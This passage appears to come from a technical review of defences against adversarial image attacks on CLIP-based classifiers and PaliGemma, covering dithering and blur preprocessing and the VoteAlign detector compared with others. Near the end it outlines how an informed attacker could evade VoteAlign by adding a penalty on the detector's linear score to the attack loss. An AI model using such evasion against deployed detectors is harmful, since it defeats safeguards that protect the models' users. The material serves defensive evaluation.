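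| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| Dithering with 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Dithering with 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% | 77.3% |

Under PGD, an ordinary blur does almost as well as dithering and blur together. Dithering adds about ten points under SIA.

The informed attack rounds the image at some or all of its steps and computes the gradient as if the rounding had done nothing (a straight-through estimator). The researchers tried five numbers of levels, each with two rounding frequencies, and reported the lowest accuracy. In at least one setting that rounded at every step, the attack was so weak that even the undefended classifier kept 91.6% accuracy, so the five settings that rounded at every step probably contributed little.

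The attack described in the paper accounts for the rounding but not for the blur. The blur-only classifier does no rounding, so the "informed" attack on it did not account for the defence it actually uses. The blur is a linear operation that an attacker could differentiate exactly, and an attack that did so might well reduce accuracy far below 77.3%.

The researchers also put dithering in front of PaliGemma, a vision-language model that contains a frozen SigLIP encoder. SIA lowered PaliGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about pictures from 95.9% to 71.0%. Three-level dithering gave 92.3% accuracy on clean images and 88.3% under attack, while a blur alone gave 87.9% under attack. The researchers did not adapt these attacks to the dithering or blur.

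### Detecting attacked images

A detector flags images that look altered without changing their classification. In VoteAlign, Wan and Yang use features from three depths of a frozen CLIP ViT-B/32, which the classifier has already computed. Three small networks, trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, score these features, and the detector averages their scores. VoteAlign flags an image only if a separate linear classifier also classifies it as altered. The check adds 2.6 milliseconds per image and uses no text.

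The next table compares it with four other detectors on ImageNet, at a budget of 3/255. TTP measures how the image responds to padding around its edges, and Feature Squeezing measures how it responds to rounding and smoothing. Defend-CLIP compares feature drift at several noise levels. The CSR row uses only the part of that method that compares the image with a blurred copy. APGD-DLR is an AutoAttack gradient attack whose loss is based on score gaps. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks that each detector caught.

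| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 clean images | PGD, 40 steps | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteAlign | 27 | 99.97% | 99.48% | 100.00% |
| TTP | 89 | 95.56% | 59.08% | 99.64% |
| CSR | 99 | 76.55% | 18.55% | 98.99% |
| Feature Squeezing | 79 | 21.46% | 34.77% | 36.56% |
| Defend-CLIP | 53 | 13.80% | 53.91% | 0.26% |

CSR's result shows why the false-alarm rate matters. Nie and colleagues report that its check separates clean from attacked images with an AUROC above 0.95 on every dataset. But when Wan and Yang allowed it about one false alarm per 1,000 images, it missed more than 80% of the APGD-DLR attacks. Unlike most of the other detectors, VoteAlign had the advantage of training on attacks with the same budget as those in the test.

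All of these attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. An attacker who knew of VoteAlign would have to fool the classifier and avoid the alarm with the same change. Because an alarm requires both tests to agree, the attacker needs to defeat only one of them. The second is itself a linear head on frozen CLIP features. With d(x) for its score, positive for images it considers attacked, the attacker could maximise

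$$L(x+\delta,y)-c\,\max\big(0,\,d(x+\delta)\big)$$

where c sets how much evasion counts. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detectors in 2017, so a test against an informed attacker is a basic requirement for a new one.

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is very low. Suppose one image in 10,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 images, VoteAlign would catch all ten attacks and raise about 27 false alarms, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. For TTP, about 90% would be wrong.

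Wan and Yang set the alarm threshold using 50,000 clean images and a target of one false alarm per 1,000. If exactly 50 of those images exceeded the threshold, the true false alarm rate could easily be above the target. They therefore choose a threshold that fewer than 40 exceed, which keeps the chance of exceeding the target rate below 5%.

This guarantee holds only if the clean images come from the same source as the images the detector will be used on. With a threshold set on ImageNet for a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%, another detector, GeoLID, flagged 57% of clean satellite images. Resetting the threshold on satellite images cut this to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%. By contrast, VoteAlign with its ImageNet threshold raised no false alarms on 2,000 satellite images or 2,000 food photographs, and five on 2,000 pictures of textures.
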